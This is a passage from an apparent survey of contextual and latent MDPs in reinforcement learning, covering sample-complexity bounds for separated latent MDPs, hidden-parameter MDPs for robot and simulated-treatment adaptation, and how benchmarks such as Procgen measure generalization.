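If the contexts differ enough, the agent can tell which one it is in from the history of an episode. A latent MDP is strongly separated, with separation $\delta$, if the transition probabilities of any two contexts differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation distance for every state and action. The lock violates this condition because most contexts behave identically at the first step. The three-drug example violates it too, since S has the same effect in both contexts.

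Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, worked out how long episodes have to be. The argument for why the history identifies the context has three steps:

1. Measure the overlap between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by $\sum_x \sqrt{p(x)q(x)}$. This is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcomes in common. If they differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation distance, the overlap is at most $\sqrt{1-\delta^2} \leq e^{-\delta^2/2}$.
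2. Each transition multiplies the overlap by at most this factor. By the time the agent has seen $W$ states, the overlap between the histories of two contexts is at most $e^{-\delta^2(W-1)/2}$, whatever policy the agent follows.
3. If the agent then guesses the most likely context, its chance of being wrong is at most $M e^{-\delta^2(W-1)/2}$.

To make this chance at most $\varepsilon$, the agent needs $2\log(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ transitions. Chen and colleagues proved that this is close to a threshold for learning as well. If episodes are shorter than a constant times

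$$\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2},$$

no algorithm can learn every strongly separated latent MDP in a polynomial number of episodes. With 10 contexts and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this expression is about 690 steps for $\delta = 0.1$ and about 28 for $\delta = 0.5$.

The proof turns a hard latent MDP into a separated one that is still hard. It splits each context into many copies and adds an extra observation whose distribution differs slightly from copy to copy, so that any two copies are separated by $\delta$. But in a short episode, a random copy of one original context looks almost the same as a random copy of another, so the extra observation barely helps the agent tell the original contexts apart. When episodes are shorter still, of order $\log(M)/\delta$ up to logarithmic factors, learning can take on the order of $A^{H-2}$ episodes.

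For longer episodes, Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns in about $M^2S^4A^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms. It requires at least

$$H \geq \frac{10\log\big(MS/(\varepsilon\delta)\big) + C}{\delta^2}$$

steps for some constant $C$. With 10 contexts, 10 states, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the logarithmic term alone comes to about 400 steps, well above the 28 in the threshold formula. With four actions, the number of episodes is then about $4 \times 10^{21}$. The exponential lower bound for the lock gives only about $10^{10}$ at the same $M$, $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$. The polynomial guarantee therefore describes how the difficulty grows, and it doesn't make a problem with 10 contexts practical.

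It still improves on the earlier result for separated contexts. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues needed episode lengths proportional to $1/\delta^4$ and a fairly accurate initial model. After each episode, their algorithm used its current model to infer the context, then updated the model as if that inference were correct. In simulations with seven contexts, 15 states and episodes of 30 steps, the agent performed as well with a good initial model as it did when shown the true context after each episode, but with a poor initial model it got stuck with a worse policy. They also proposed a method for finding the initial model. On a smaller problem with three contexts, this method used a million short episodes and failed when the separation was below 0.2.

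Requiring a difference for every state and action is often unrealistic, since two types of patient may respond identically to most drugs. Chen and colleagues also cover contexts that are separated only over whole episodes. For example, every history of $N$ steps might be possible in just one context. Learning then takes a polynomial number of episodes if $H \geq 2N$, but can take exponentially many if episodes are much shorter. Roughly, the agent has to be able to identify the context from the first part of the episode in time to use it, and again from the rest so that it can learn from what happened early on.

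Chen and colleagues proved that even approximating the best return in a latent MDP is NP-hard when the model is known and its contexts are strongly separated. Their planner tracks the full history until the context is clear, then follows the best policy for that context. Its running time is a polynomial times about $(SA)^{2\log(M/\varepsilon)/\delta^2}$, which is around $10^{88}$ in the example with $\delta = 0.5$. Longer episodes make the model easier to learn but don't reduce the planning time.

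### What "tractable" means without assumptions

The lock needs exponentially many episodes in $M$, but the simplest general method is exponential in the episode length $H$, because it treats every history as a separate state and $A$ actions produce at least $A^H$ histories. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that avoids exponential dependence on $H$ without assuming anything about how the contexts differ.

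Parts of an episode can be enough to tell models apart. In the three-drug example, one dose of L per patient can't show whether there are two types of patient or the drug works at random, but two doses can. More contexts can require more complicated patterns across steps. Kwon and colleagues proved that patterns across at most $2M-1$ steps are enough to compare two models with $M$ contexts each, however long the episode is. Their proof places checkpoints in the episode and eliminates at least one context from one of the two models at each checkpoint. The models have $2M$ contexts between them, so $2M-1$ checkpoints are enough.

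The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Keep a set of models that explain the data almost as well as the best one.
2. Look for a memoryless policy for which two of these models predict clearly different episodes. If there is none, stop, and plan with any model in the set.
3. Otherwise, add this policy to a list of test policies. Collect data by switching between test policies at up to $2M-1$ points in the episode, sometimes taking a random action at the switch.
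4. Remove the models that no longer fit.

Memoryless policies are enough for testing because two models that agree closely on all of them also agree on policies with memory, although the error grows by a factor exponential in $M$. Each round at least doubles the agent's probability of getting from some state to another in one of the contexts. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the algorithm stops after about $MS^2H$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

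The total number of episodes is of order

$$\left(M^4S^6A^4H^7\right)^{2M-1}\,\frac{M^4H^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

times logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. For a fixed $M$, this is a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, which is the sense of "tractable" in the title. The lower bound is also a polynomial in $S$ and $A$ for a fixed $M$, so the two match up to polynomial factors. But $M$ is in the exponent of both, and the number of episodes is still exponential in the number of contexts.

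The polynomial is also very large. With two contexts, 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, the first factor alone is about $7 \times 10^{49}$, while the lower bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 40,000 episodes. For the same two contexts, that factor falls below $4^H$ only when episodes are longer than about 120 steps. The theorem shows that the number of episodes need not grow exponentially with episode length, but it doesn't provide a usable method. It also doesn't bound the computation needed to search for the policy in step 2 or to plan at the end.

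Kwon and colleagues left open how much of the gap between the exponents can be closed. They also asked whether an algorithm could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in every latent MDP, with a factor polynomial in $S$ and $A$ for fixed $M$. Their guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, and regret may be high during the exploration before that. For applications such as medicine, they suggested looking for weaker and more realistic kinds of separation, or for problems in which far fewer than $2M-1$ steps are enough to distinguish the models.

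## Hidden-parameter MDPs: contexts as unknown physical quantities

The combination lock is hard because each of its contexts has its own arbitrary rules. Physical systems usually have much more in common. Two baseball bats obey the same equations with different masses and lengths, so an agent that has learned to swing several bats should need only a few swings to adjust to a new one. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, used this example to introduce the hidden-parameter MDP, which later papers write as a tuple

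$$(S, A, W, T, R, \gamma, P_W).$$

$W$ is the set of possible parameter vectors. At the start of each instance, such as a new bat, the environment draws a vector $w$ from the distribution $P_W$ and keeps it fixed and hidden from the agent. The next state is drawn from $T(s' \mid s, a, w)$. The functions $T$ and $R$ are the same for every instance, so instances differ only in the few numbers in $w$.

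The vector $w$ is a hidden context and $P_W$ is the context distribution, so *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) classifies the model as a special case of the contextual MDP. But Doshi-Velez and Konidaris let an instance last for several episodes. The agent knows when a new instance begins, and it keeps what it has learned about $w$ until then. Some of the results below therefore don't measure zero-shot transfer, because the agent has already practiced in the new context for at least one episode.

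A latent MDP with 50 contexts has 50 separate sets of transition probabilities, and knowing them all doesn't help with a 51st. In a hidden-parameter MDP, data from all 50 contexts help to estimate one function $T$, and for the 51st the agent only has to find the parameter $w$. A hidden-parameter MDP can also have infinitely many contexts, which would make the bounds for latent MDPs useless.

### Identifying a mass by pushing

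Suppose a robot pushes an object whose mass $m$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A standard push moves the object by $1/m$ (1 or 0.5), plus zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

1. The average movement over $n$ pushes has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.
2. The best rule is to guess mass 1 if this average is above 0.75, the midpoint, and mass 2 otherwise.
3. The midpoint is 0.25 away from either true value, or $\sqrt{n}/2$ standard deviations. The guess is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{n}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

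| Pushes | Chance of guessing the wrong mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 15.9% |
| 16 | 2.3% |
| 36 | 0.13% |

If the mass can take any value, the robot can estimate $w = 1/m$ instead. A push of strength $u$ moves the object by $\Delta = uw$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the initial belief about $w$ is a normal distribution, it stays normal, and two numbers describe it. One is the precision $P$, which is 1 divided by the variance, and the other is $h$, the precision times the mean. Each push updates them by

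$$P \leftarrow P + \frac{u^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{u\,\Delta}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a push of strength 1 adds 4 to the precision and a push of strength 2 adds 16. Four pushes of strength 2 are therefore as informative as 16 of strength 1. The robot can use these formulas only because it already knows how mass affects movement. Otherwise, it would have to learn the object's behaviour from scratch.

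### Learning the shared structure

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris wanted to learn this structure from data, without equations and without knowing how many hidden parameters there are. For instance $b$, they modelled the change in state variable $d$ after action $a$ as

$$s'_d - s_d = \sum_k z_{kad}\, w_{kb}\, f_{kad}(s) + \text{noise}.$$

- The basis functions $f_{kad}$ describe how factor $k$ affects movement in each state. They are the same for all instances. Their prior is a Gaussian process, which can favour smooth functions.
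- The weight $w_{kb}$ is the strength of factor $k$ in instance $b$. The first weight is always 1, so the first basis function describes the average dynamics.
- The switch $z_{kad}$ is 1 if factor $k$ matters for that variable and action, and 0 otherwise. Its prior is an Indian buffet process, which allows an unlimited number of factors but expects each prediction to need only a few.

The method first fits the functions, switches and weights to a batch of data from several instances. In a new instance, it keeps the functions and switches fixed and updates only the weights, using the formulas from the pushing example with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers.

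The method's predictions were tested on a cart balancing a pole whose mass and length varied between instances. It found four factors in all five runs. The second rose with both the pole's mass and its length, and the third rose with mass alone. After 50 observations from an instance, the squared error in predicting the change in the pole's angular velocity was $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a single Gaussian process that ignored which instance the data came from. The overall error hardly improved because most of it came from predicting the pole's angle, whose change depends directly on angular velocity rather than on mass or length.

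The pole's mass and length don't change the best policy here, since the cart should always move towards the side where the pole is falling. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris therefore tested control on Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent swings upright by applying torque at the middle joint. With varying masses, their agent performed nearly as well by the second episode as one that planned with the true model. An agent that started from an average model took about 15 episodes to reach a similar level. Half of the 16 mass settings in this test were also in the training batch, so the experiment only partly tests performance in new contexts.

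### A neural network with the parameters as input

A practical flaw of the 2013 model is that it needs data on the same combinations of states and actions from every training instance, because it compares instances at a common set of states. A researcher can move a robot to the same positions every time, but can't put every patient through the same states of illness. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, trace this flaw to the weighted sum, which treats uncertainty about the weights as independent of the state. The sum also works poorly when the parameters and the state interact nonlinearly.

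They replaced it with a single Bayesian neural network that takes the state, action and parameters together as input:

$$s' \approx \hat{T}(s, a, w_b) + \text{noise}.$$

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. In a simple navigation task with two kinds of instance, the predictions for one kind were three times as uncertain in an area where all the data came from the other kind. Training the network on 300 episodes of this task took a little over 8 hours, compared with almost 70 hours for a version with Gaussian processes.

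For a new instance, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a starting value of $w_b$ from the prior and run one exploratory episode.
2. Adjust $w_b$, with the network fixed, until the predictions fit the observed transitions. Then alternate small updates to the network and to $w_b$.
3. Simulate 500 episodes with the fitted model and train a policy on them.
4. Use this policy in the real instance, and refit if the predictions become inaccurate.

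The most demanding test was a simulation of HIV treatment. Six blood markers describe the patient's state. Every five days the agent chooses one of two classes of drug, both, or neither, and an episode lasts 200 steps, or 1,000 days. Killian and colleagues count 22 hidden parameters, such as infection and cell death rates, although the chosen treatment determines two of these, the drug efficacies. The model summarized the differences between patients in five numbers.

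After one episode with a new patient, this agent had a better policy than the four alternatives. The weighted-sum version came second, and an average model for all patients came third. A model trained only on the new patient's first episode was too inaccurate to be useful.

The result shows that five numbers can capture enough of a complicated system to improve control, but the experiment was very different from clinical practice. The agent explores during the first episode, which represents nearly three years of treatment. The training data came from 500 episodes for each of five simulated patients, or about 6,800 years of treatment in total.

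### Adapting within a single episode

Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, required the agent to adapt within the only episode it gets. Their method, SEPT, begins each episode with a short probe, in which a separate policy acts for a few steps. An encoder turns the resulting states and actions into an estimate $\hat{z}$ of the context, and a control policy $\pi(a \mid s, \hat{z})$ acts for the rest of the episode. In the HIV task, the probe lasts 8 steps, or 40 days. At test time, the agent does no further training and doesn't need to see rewards.

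The table gives the average number of steps to solve the navigation and Acrobot tasks, and the computing time for one HIV test episode. In the navigation task, a hidden variable reverses the effect of every action. Failed episodes count as 50 steps in navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

| Method | Navigation, steps | Acrobot, steps | HIV, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on all instances | 49 | 114 | 0.42 |
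| One policy trained on the hardest instances | 49 | 91 | 0.45 |
| MAML, one training update during the test | 49 | 99 | 0.48 |
| Killian and colleagues' network, refitted every 10 steps | 34 | 169 | 1,400 |
| SEPT | 20 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 12 | 88 | 0.45 |

A policy that doesn't identify the context almost never succeeds in navigation. Identification seems unnecessary in Acrobot, where one policy trained on the hardest instances did slightly better than SEPT. Non-overlapping and overlapping contexts showed the same contrast earlier.

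In the HIV task, SEPT earned significantly more reward than every other method, including the policy given the true parameters. That policy did no better than the single policy trained on all patients. Yang and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples to learn how to use the hidden parameters, which they count as 12 rather than 22. The Bayesian network failed to adapt within one episode.

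SEPT rewards its probe for producing episodes that the encoder and its matching decoder model well, but such episodes can be uninformative. In the pushing example, this reward would favour leaving the object alone, because the outcome of a push depends on the unknown mass and is harder to predict. Yang and colleagues argue that randomness in the environment prevents this problem, but in the example the noise is the same whether or not the robot pushes. Still, their reward did better in the navigation and HIV experiments than the opposite reward, which favours unpredictable episodes.

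### Hidden parameters in the reward

The original model keeps the reward function fixed. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, let hidden parameters affect both the dynamics and the reward. For example, a robot arm might carry an unknown weight to an unknown target. They compared a model that uses one hidden vector for everything with one that uses a separate vector for each source of variation. Three sources with 10 values each give 1,000 combinations, but a model with separate vectors might learn from examples of only the 30 individual values. The designer has to know the sources of variation in advance.

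In their main experiment, a simulated four-legged ant had to infer which of its legs was disabled and which of seven directions to run in. The researchers trained the model on 12 of the 28 combinations. At each step, the agent simulated 512 action sequences, each with values of the hidden vectors drawn from its current belief, and took the first action of the best sequence. It updated the belief every 10 steps.

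On new combinations of leg and direction, both models earned more reward than PEARL, a method that learns a policy without a model of the dynamics, and needed less than a tenth of the data. The model with a single vector did as well as the one with separate vectors. On an eighth direction absent from training, the model with separate vectors did best. The eight directions are evenly spaced around a circle, so the new one lies between two that the agent had practised. This seems better described as interpolation than as extrapolation, the term Perez and colleagues use.

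### Robots that estimate parameters as they work

Recent robotics research applies the same idea to large pretrained policies. These policies choose actions from camera images, which can't show that a mug is full or a joint is worn. In *RoboAda* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues leave such a policy unchanged and correct the commands it sends:

1. After a short sequence of actions, a model trained on the original robot calculates which commands would have caused the observed motion in that robot. If the robot has lost half its strength, these are half the commands actually sent.
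2. For each direction of movement, Bayesian regression fits two descriptions of the change. One has a constant gain and offset, and the other also depends on the robot's state. A third hypothesis is that nothing has changed.
3. Each hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the latest motion well before the method fitted it to those data.
4. The next commands minimize the expected squared difference between the planned and the actual motion.

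The regression uses the same kind of normal belief as the 2013 method, but gives old data less weight. In simulation, it found the true gain within four to six sequences of actions. Averaged over five pretrained policies and eleven physical changes, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. For one of the policies, success rose from 72.7% to 93.0% under systematic disturbances to its actions, but only from 58.9% to 62.8% under disturbances that averaged zero. We would expect this difference if the improvement comes from estimating something that stays constant.

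Other methods estimate $w$ without specifying what it means. In *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), a robot handles visually identical objects that differ in centre of mass or friction. It learns a vector for each object from demonstrations, and for a new object it adjusts the vector whenever its predictions are wrong. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) also updates a hidden vector, after each attempt at a task. Although training never used the true centre of mass of the bars the robot handled, a small separate network could accurately predict it from the vector at the successful attempt. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) instead trains a model to predict the hidden parameters explicitly, and reports a 41% gain in average reward over five tasks, two of which had hidden parameters in the reward.

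### Estimating parameters and planning to learn them

Most of these robots learn about $w$ from whatever they happen to be doing. Planning in belief space goes further, because it values an action partly for the information it will provide. Suppose the robot in the pushing example has to slide the object into a bin with one final shove, and the right force depends on the mass. Success earns 1 and each test push costs 0.01. With $n$ test pushes, the expected return is

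$$\Phi(\sqrt{n}/2) - 0.01n.$$

This is 0.5 with no test pushes, about 0.84 with 9 and about 0.82 with 16. A belief-space planner would make the test pushes. It could do slightly better by deciding after each one whether to continue, as in the tiger problem. A robot that planned with its average estimate, a movement of 0.75 per push, would choose a force that suits neither mass.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris did plan with average weights, because exact planning in belief space is PSPACE-complete even when the physical state is visible. They mention work by Bai, Hsu and Lee that does plan in belief space for a very similar model, but assumes that $T$ is known. RoboAda's method takes uncertainty into account in a limited way. Suppose a command $x$ produces a motion $ax$, the belief about the gain $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and the planned motion is $p$. Minimizing the expected squared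 error gives

$$x = \frac{\mu\, p}{\mu^2 + v}.$$

If the gain is known to be 0.5, the command is $2p$. If 0.5 is an estimate with a variance of 0.05, the command is about $1.67p$, so the correction is smaller when the estimate is less certain. But the method never chooses a command to learn more. It is probably adequate for a weak motor, because every movement provides evidence of the weakness. It is less suitable when the useful evidence comes only from an action the task doesn't otherwise require.

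*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) adds a bonus to the reward for actions that provide information about the hidden parameters. This is much easier than planning over beliefs, but someone has to choose the size of the bonus, and the robot may collect information that is irrelevant to its task.

### Parameters that motion cannot reveal

Yu and colleagues also point out that many parameters are hard or impossible to identify. For example, when a four-legged robot walks badly on ice, the cause may be the ice or its own worn motors. They measure this difficulty with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the observed motion. Its eigenvalues measure the information available about different combinations of parameters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate must have a large error along any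 combination with a small eigenvalue.

Suppose the robot in the pushing example knows neither its own strength $g$ nor the mass $m$, and each push moves the object by $g/m$. With $g = m = 1$ and 16 pushes, the matrix is

$$\frac{16}{0.25}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 128 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction in which strength and mass increase together, which leaves the movement unchanged. More pushes raise the first eigenvalue, but the second stays at zero.

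This doesn't always affect control. If two parameter vectors give the same transition probabilities for every state and action, and the rewards don't depend on the parameters, they define the same context-MDP and have the same best policy. The robot can push the object just as well if it knows only the ratio. But the ambiguity becomes a problem when the two explanations predict different results for an action the robot hasn't tried yet, such as moving its empty arm, where only its strength matters. Zhang and colleagues' results show how a change of situation can separate two causes. An unexpectedly heavy object caused a downward offset only after the robot had grasped it, whereas a weaker controller caused no such offset.

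Yu and colleagues' method focuses on parameters that the data can reveal and reduces the influence of the others on the information bonus. In navigation and manipulation tasks, these two steps improved performance by 35.23% and 21.98% respectively. *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters* (Reale and Russell, 2022) compares contexts without naming their parameters. It measures the distance between two contexts by how much a learned model's predictions differ between them, so contexts that behave identically end up together. The experiments varied gravity, joint strength, and a drone's payload and surrounding temperature, but only one hidden parameter at a time.

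### When a short, fixed vector is not enough

Payloads shift and tyres wear out, so $w$ may change while the robot is working. Suppose a robot has pushed an object of mass 2 a hundred times when half the load falls off. If it gives every push equal weight, the average movement takes about another hundred pushes to cross the midpoint between its old and new values. Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, therefore test for sudden changes in the dynamics as a ground vehicle crosses different terrain.

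Some differences also can't be described by a few numbers. In one real-robot task from *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025), the robot slides a block whose friction varies across its six faces and with the direction of sliding. The paper treats the friction for the current grasp and placement as the hidden parameter. But turning the block over changes this friction, and in a contextual MDP no action may change the context. The task fits the model if the state includes the current face and the context includes the friction of every face in every direction. The context then stays fixed, but with eight directions per face it has 48 numbers, and sliding the block on one face provides no information about the others unless their frictions are related.

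The layout of a maze is an even clearer case. A square grid of 100 cells has 180 places between neighbouring cells where a wall could be, and if the walls are independent, a full description of the maze has to specify whether each place has one. An agent can still learn general rules for exploring mazes, but it has to discover the walls of each new maze one by one.

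## Which benchmarks the model fits

Benchmarks vary the starting state, such as the walls of a maze, more often than the dynamics, such as the mass of an object. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state between contexts, 29 vary what the agent sees, 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics.

Every benchmark fits the definition, since even a single fixed task counts as a contextual MDP. How useful the model is for a benchmark depends on what the context is, whether the contexts have a structure that relates them, whether the agent sees the context, and how researchers choose the training and test contexts.

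### Procgen

Procgen is the best-known benchmark for generalization in reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of 16 simple video games, including CoinRun. Each game generates its levels from seeds. A level's seed determines its layout, its artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The seed is the context, and each game is a separate contextual MDP.

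The standard experiment on the easy setting has three steps:

1. Train an agent on 200 levels of one game for 25 million time steps.
2. Test it on the full distribution of levels, with no further training.
3. Rescale the returns so that they run from about 0 for a very poor policy to about 1 for the best possible one, and average over the games.

The 200 training levels are a negligible share of the full distribution, but some researchers still exclude them from testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upwards. The hard setting uses 500 training levels.

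The agent sees a small image of the game but not the seed. Showing it the seed would only make the training levels easier to memorize, since the agent couldn't infer anything about a new level from its seed. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need little memory, so the current image usually contains most of what the agent needs. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) argues that the current image isn't always enough, because two levels can look alike at one moment and still require different actions.

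### How many levels close the gap

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, using the hard setting and 200 million steps of PPO. The agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In many games, the return on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, by contrast, larger training sets are usually harder to fit. The researchers attributed the rise to a varied set of levels acting as a curriculum.

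Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, ran a similar experiment with generated levels of Super Mario Bros. They trained three kinds of agent, which all earned rewards for progress and for finishing the level. One kind, the killer, also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and another, the collector, for picking up coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unseen levels that each agent won.

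| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

More levels generally helped, but the benefit didn't stop at any single number. The killer did worse with 50,000 levels than with 10,000, possibly because every agent trained for the same total number of steps and so had less practice on each level when there were more of them. The percentages also overstate how reliably the agents won, because a level counted as won if the agent finished it in any of 10 tries. If all the levels were equally hard, a success rate of about 18% per try would be enough to produce the collector's 85.5%.

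### Recent results with 200 levels

Agents have become better at generalizing from 200 Procgen levels, but a gap remains. Jesson and Jiang gave the agent the last 16 images instead of one, and used a larger network that processes them as a sequence. The average test score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of results, rose from 0.43 to 0.70. A smaller version of these changes did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games, so the benefit depends on the learning algorithm.

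In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) got a test score of 0.674 with PPO, averaged in the same way, by rendering the games at 112 × 112 pixels instead of 64 × 64 and using a network suited to larger images. Most of their agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels. For the best network, the gap between training and test scores was about 0.3 at the lowest resolution and 0.23 at the highest. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, so low image resolution probably caused part of what looked like a failure to generalize.

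The scores of 0.70 and 0.674 aren't directly comparable. Jesson and Jiang averaged returns from the end of training, while the network was still changing, whereas Trumpp and colleagues ran 2,500 episodes with each finished policy.

A trained policy's score depends on whether the test samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two methods on unseen levels of eight games. In Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random actions scored 1.17. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, 25.8 against 22.9. Of 12 published Procgen codebases, 11 test on held-out levels, and nine of those sample actions without an explicit choice in the test code.

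Keshari recommends reporting the random policy's return on both the training levels and the unseen levels. In Heist, longer training raised the return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve the return on unseen levels, which was indistinguishable from random. A reader given only the gap between the two returns couldn't tell that the agent had learned nothing that transferred. These experiments used a small training budget and few runs, so they are better evidence about how to measure generalization than about how well agents can play Procgen.

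### Why seeds have no useful structure

Interpolation is undefined for seeds because their numbers are only labels. Renumbering Procgen's levels at random would not change the benchmark, but shuffling the masses of a set of boxes would break the link between a box's mass and how far a push moves it. The Hoeffding bound still applies to seeds, but methods that rely on nearby contexts having similar dynamics can't use seeds as contexts.

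When the context is a seed, researchers can study only the effect of the number of training contexts. Kirk and colleagues distinguish training on one context, on a small set, and on everything except some held-out seeds. They found no purely procedural benchmark that trained on one context. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) has since trained agents on a single level each in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds, and tested each agent on 1,000 other levels. It used this setup because building a predictor of generalization required a wide range of generalization scores, including zero.

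Experimenters choose which of a game's contexts to use for training and which for testing. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains and evaluates agents on the same 200 fixed levels of each Procgen game. This is a reasonable way to compare how well algorithms learn, but the scores are training returns and don't measure performance on new levels.

The levels do have meaningful features, such as the number of enemies. The generator sets these features from the seed, but researchers see only the seed unless they inspect the generator or measure the finished levels. Arimura and colleagues did a little of this when they kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies. They did not filter the training levels this way, so their test distribution differs somewhat from the training distribution. They also acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without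 measuring how diverse the levels were.

### The argument over procedural generation

Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not rely purely on procedural generation. If an agent does badly on new Procgen levels, researchers can't tell from the score whether the cause is unfamiliar artwork, a new layout or more enemies. They can't isolate one of these problems without modifying the generator, and they can't easily check whether a test level contains a new combination of familiar elements.

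CoinRun supports this argument, because researchers had to change where the generator puts the coin to discover that agents were ignoring it.

The main argument for procedural generation is that people can't design enough levels by hand. Cobbe and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark that split Sonic the Hedgehog levels into training and test sets. It had so few training levels that agents struggled to generalize, which made progress hard to measure. A generator can also produce combinations that its designer never thought to test. Kirk and colleagues accept that generation is often the only good way to get highly varied starting states.

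They therefore recommend combining the two approaches. In MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, a researcher can specify some parts of a level and let a generator fill in the rest. The penetration-testing simulator NASimJax similarly combines a seed with adjustable settings, such as how densely the parts of a computer network are connected. Simon and colleagues found that training on sparsely connected networks improved generalization, even to networks denser than any in training. A benchmark with only seeds could not have produced this finding, because a seed's value doesn't indicate how dense the network is. The combined approach seems clearly better where the extra programming is practical, since it keeps the variety and adds control.

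### Contexts that change only the picture

The Distracting Control Suite varies object colours and the camera angle. Its contexts have more structure because they affect only the observation function $\phi$, which determines the camera images the agent sees, and leave the transitions and rewards unchanged.

This makes perfect generalization possible in principle. Suppose a function $g$ recovers the underlying state from the image in every context, so that $g(\phi(s', c)) = s'$. A policy that acts on the output of $g$ then takes the same actions in every context and earns the same return, so its generalization gap is zero. In practice, $g$ would need several recent images, because one image doesn't show how fast things are moving. $g$ also can't exist if some camera angle hides part of the robot.

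The difficulty is therefore perceptual, and the agent doesn't need to know the context as long as it can ignore the context's effects. So researchers can reasonably train on a single context here and test on many. Recolouring a training image doesn't change the right action, so they can create useful examples without simulating a new context. This doesn't work for a change in mass, which may require a different action.

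A camera angle is a number, so researchers can test angles inside or outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues considered this suite the most complete of several similar ones and wrote that methods at the time could not solve its hardest combinations of distractions.

### Contexts that set the goal

When the context determines the goal, the agent can't ignore the context. For example, a robot facing the same table has to act differently when told to put a mug in the sink than when told to put it on a shelf.

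*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual MDP in which each context is a task, consisting of an instruction and a scene. The task can affect the rewards, transitions and starting state, and the robot receives the instruction as text. The distributions of training and test tasks may differ.

They start with a large pretrained policy that can already do many tasks some of the time. In each round of training, the robot attempts every training task several times with a fixed policy, and an update follows. The researchers compared three kinds of update:

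1. Train the policy to imitate its own successful attempts.
2. Leave the policy alone, but train a critic to estimate the value of actions. The robot then generates several candidate actions and takes the one that the critic rates highest.
3. Train a critic and use it to change the policy.

All three methods improved performance on unseen tasks to some degree when the training tasks were diverse enough. The methods with a critic generalized substantially better than imitation, and using the critic to change the policy worked best. Training on tasks that required different strategies was particularly important, so counting contexts would again leave out part of what affects generalization.

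The critic-based methods even generalized to new types of object. Kirk and colleagues rank new values of an unordered factor, such as object type, as the hardest kind of generalization and expect it to require prior knowledge. Here the pretrained policy provides some. The test tasks are new only relative to the second phase of training, and the pretraining data may have included similar ones. The contextual MDP describes the second phase well but leaves out pretraining, which probably accounts for much of the result.

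### Atari and other nearly fixed tasks

A standard Atari experiment trains and tests an agent on the same game. The games are deterministic, so researchers add some variety by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, as *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. An ordinary MDP describes this experiment as well as a contextual MDP with that number as the context, because the number barely changes the task and has the same distribution in training and testing.

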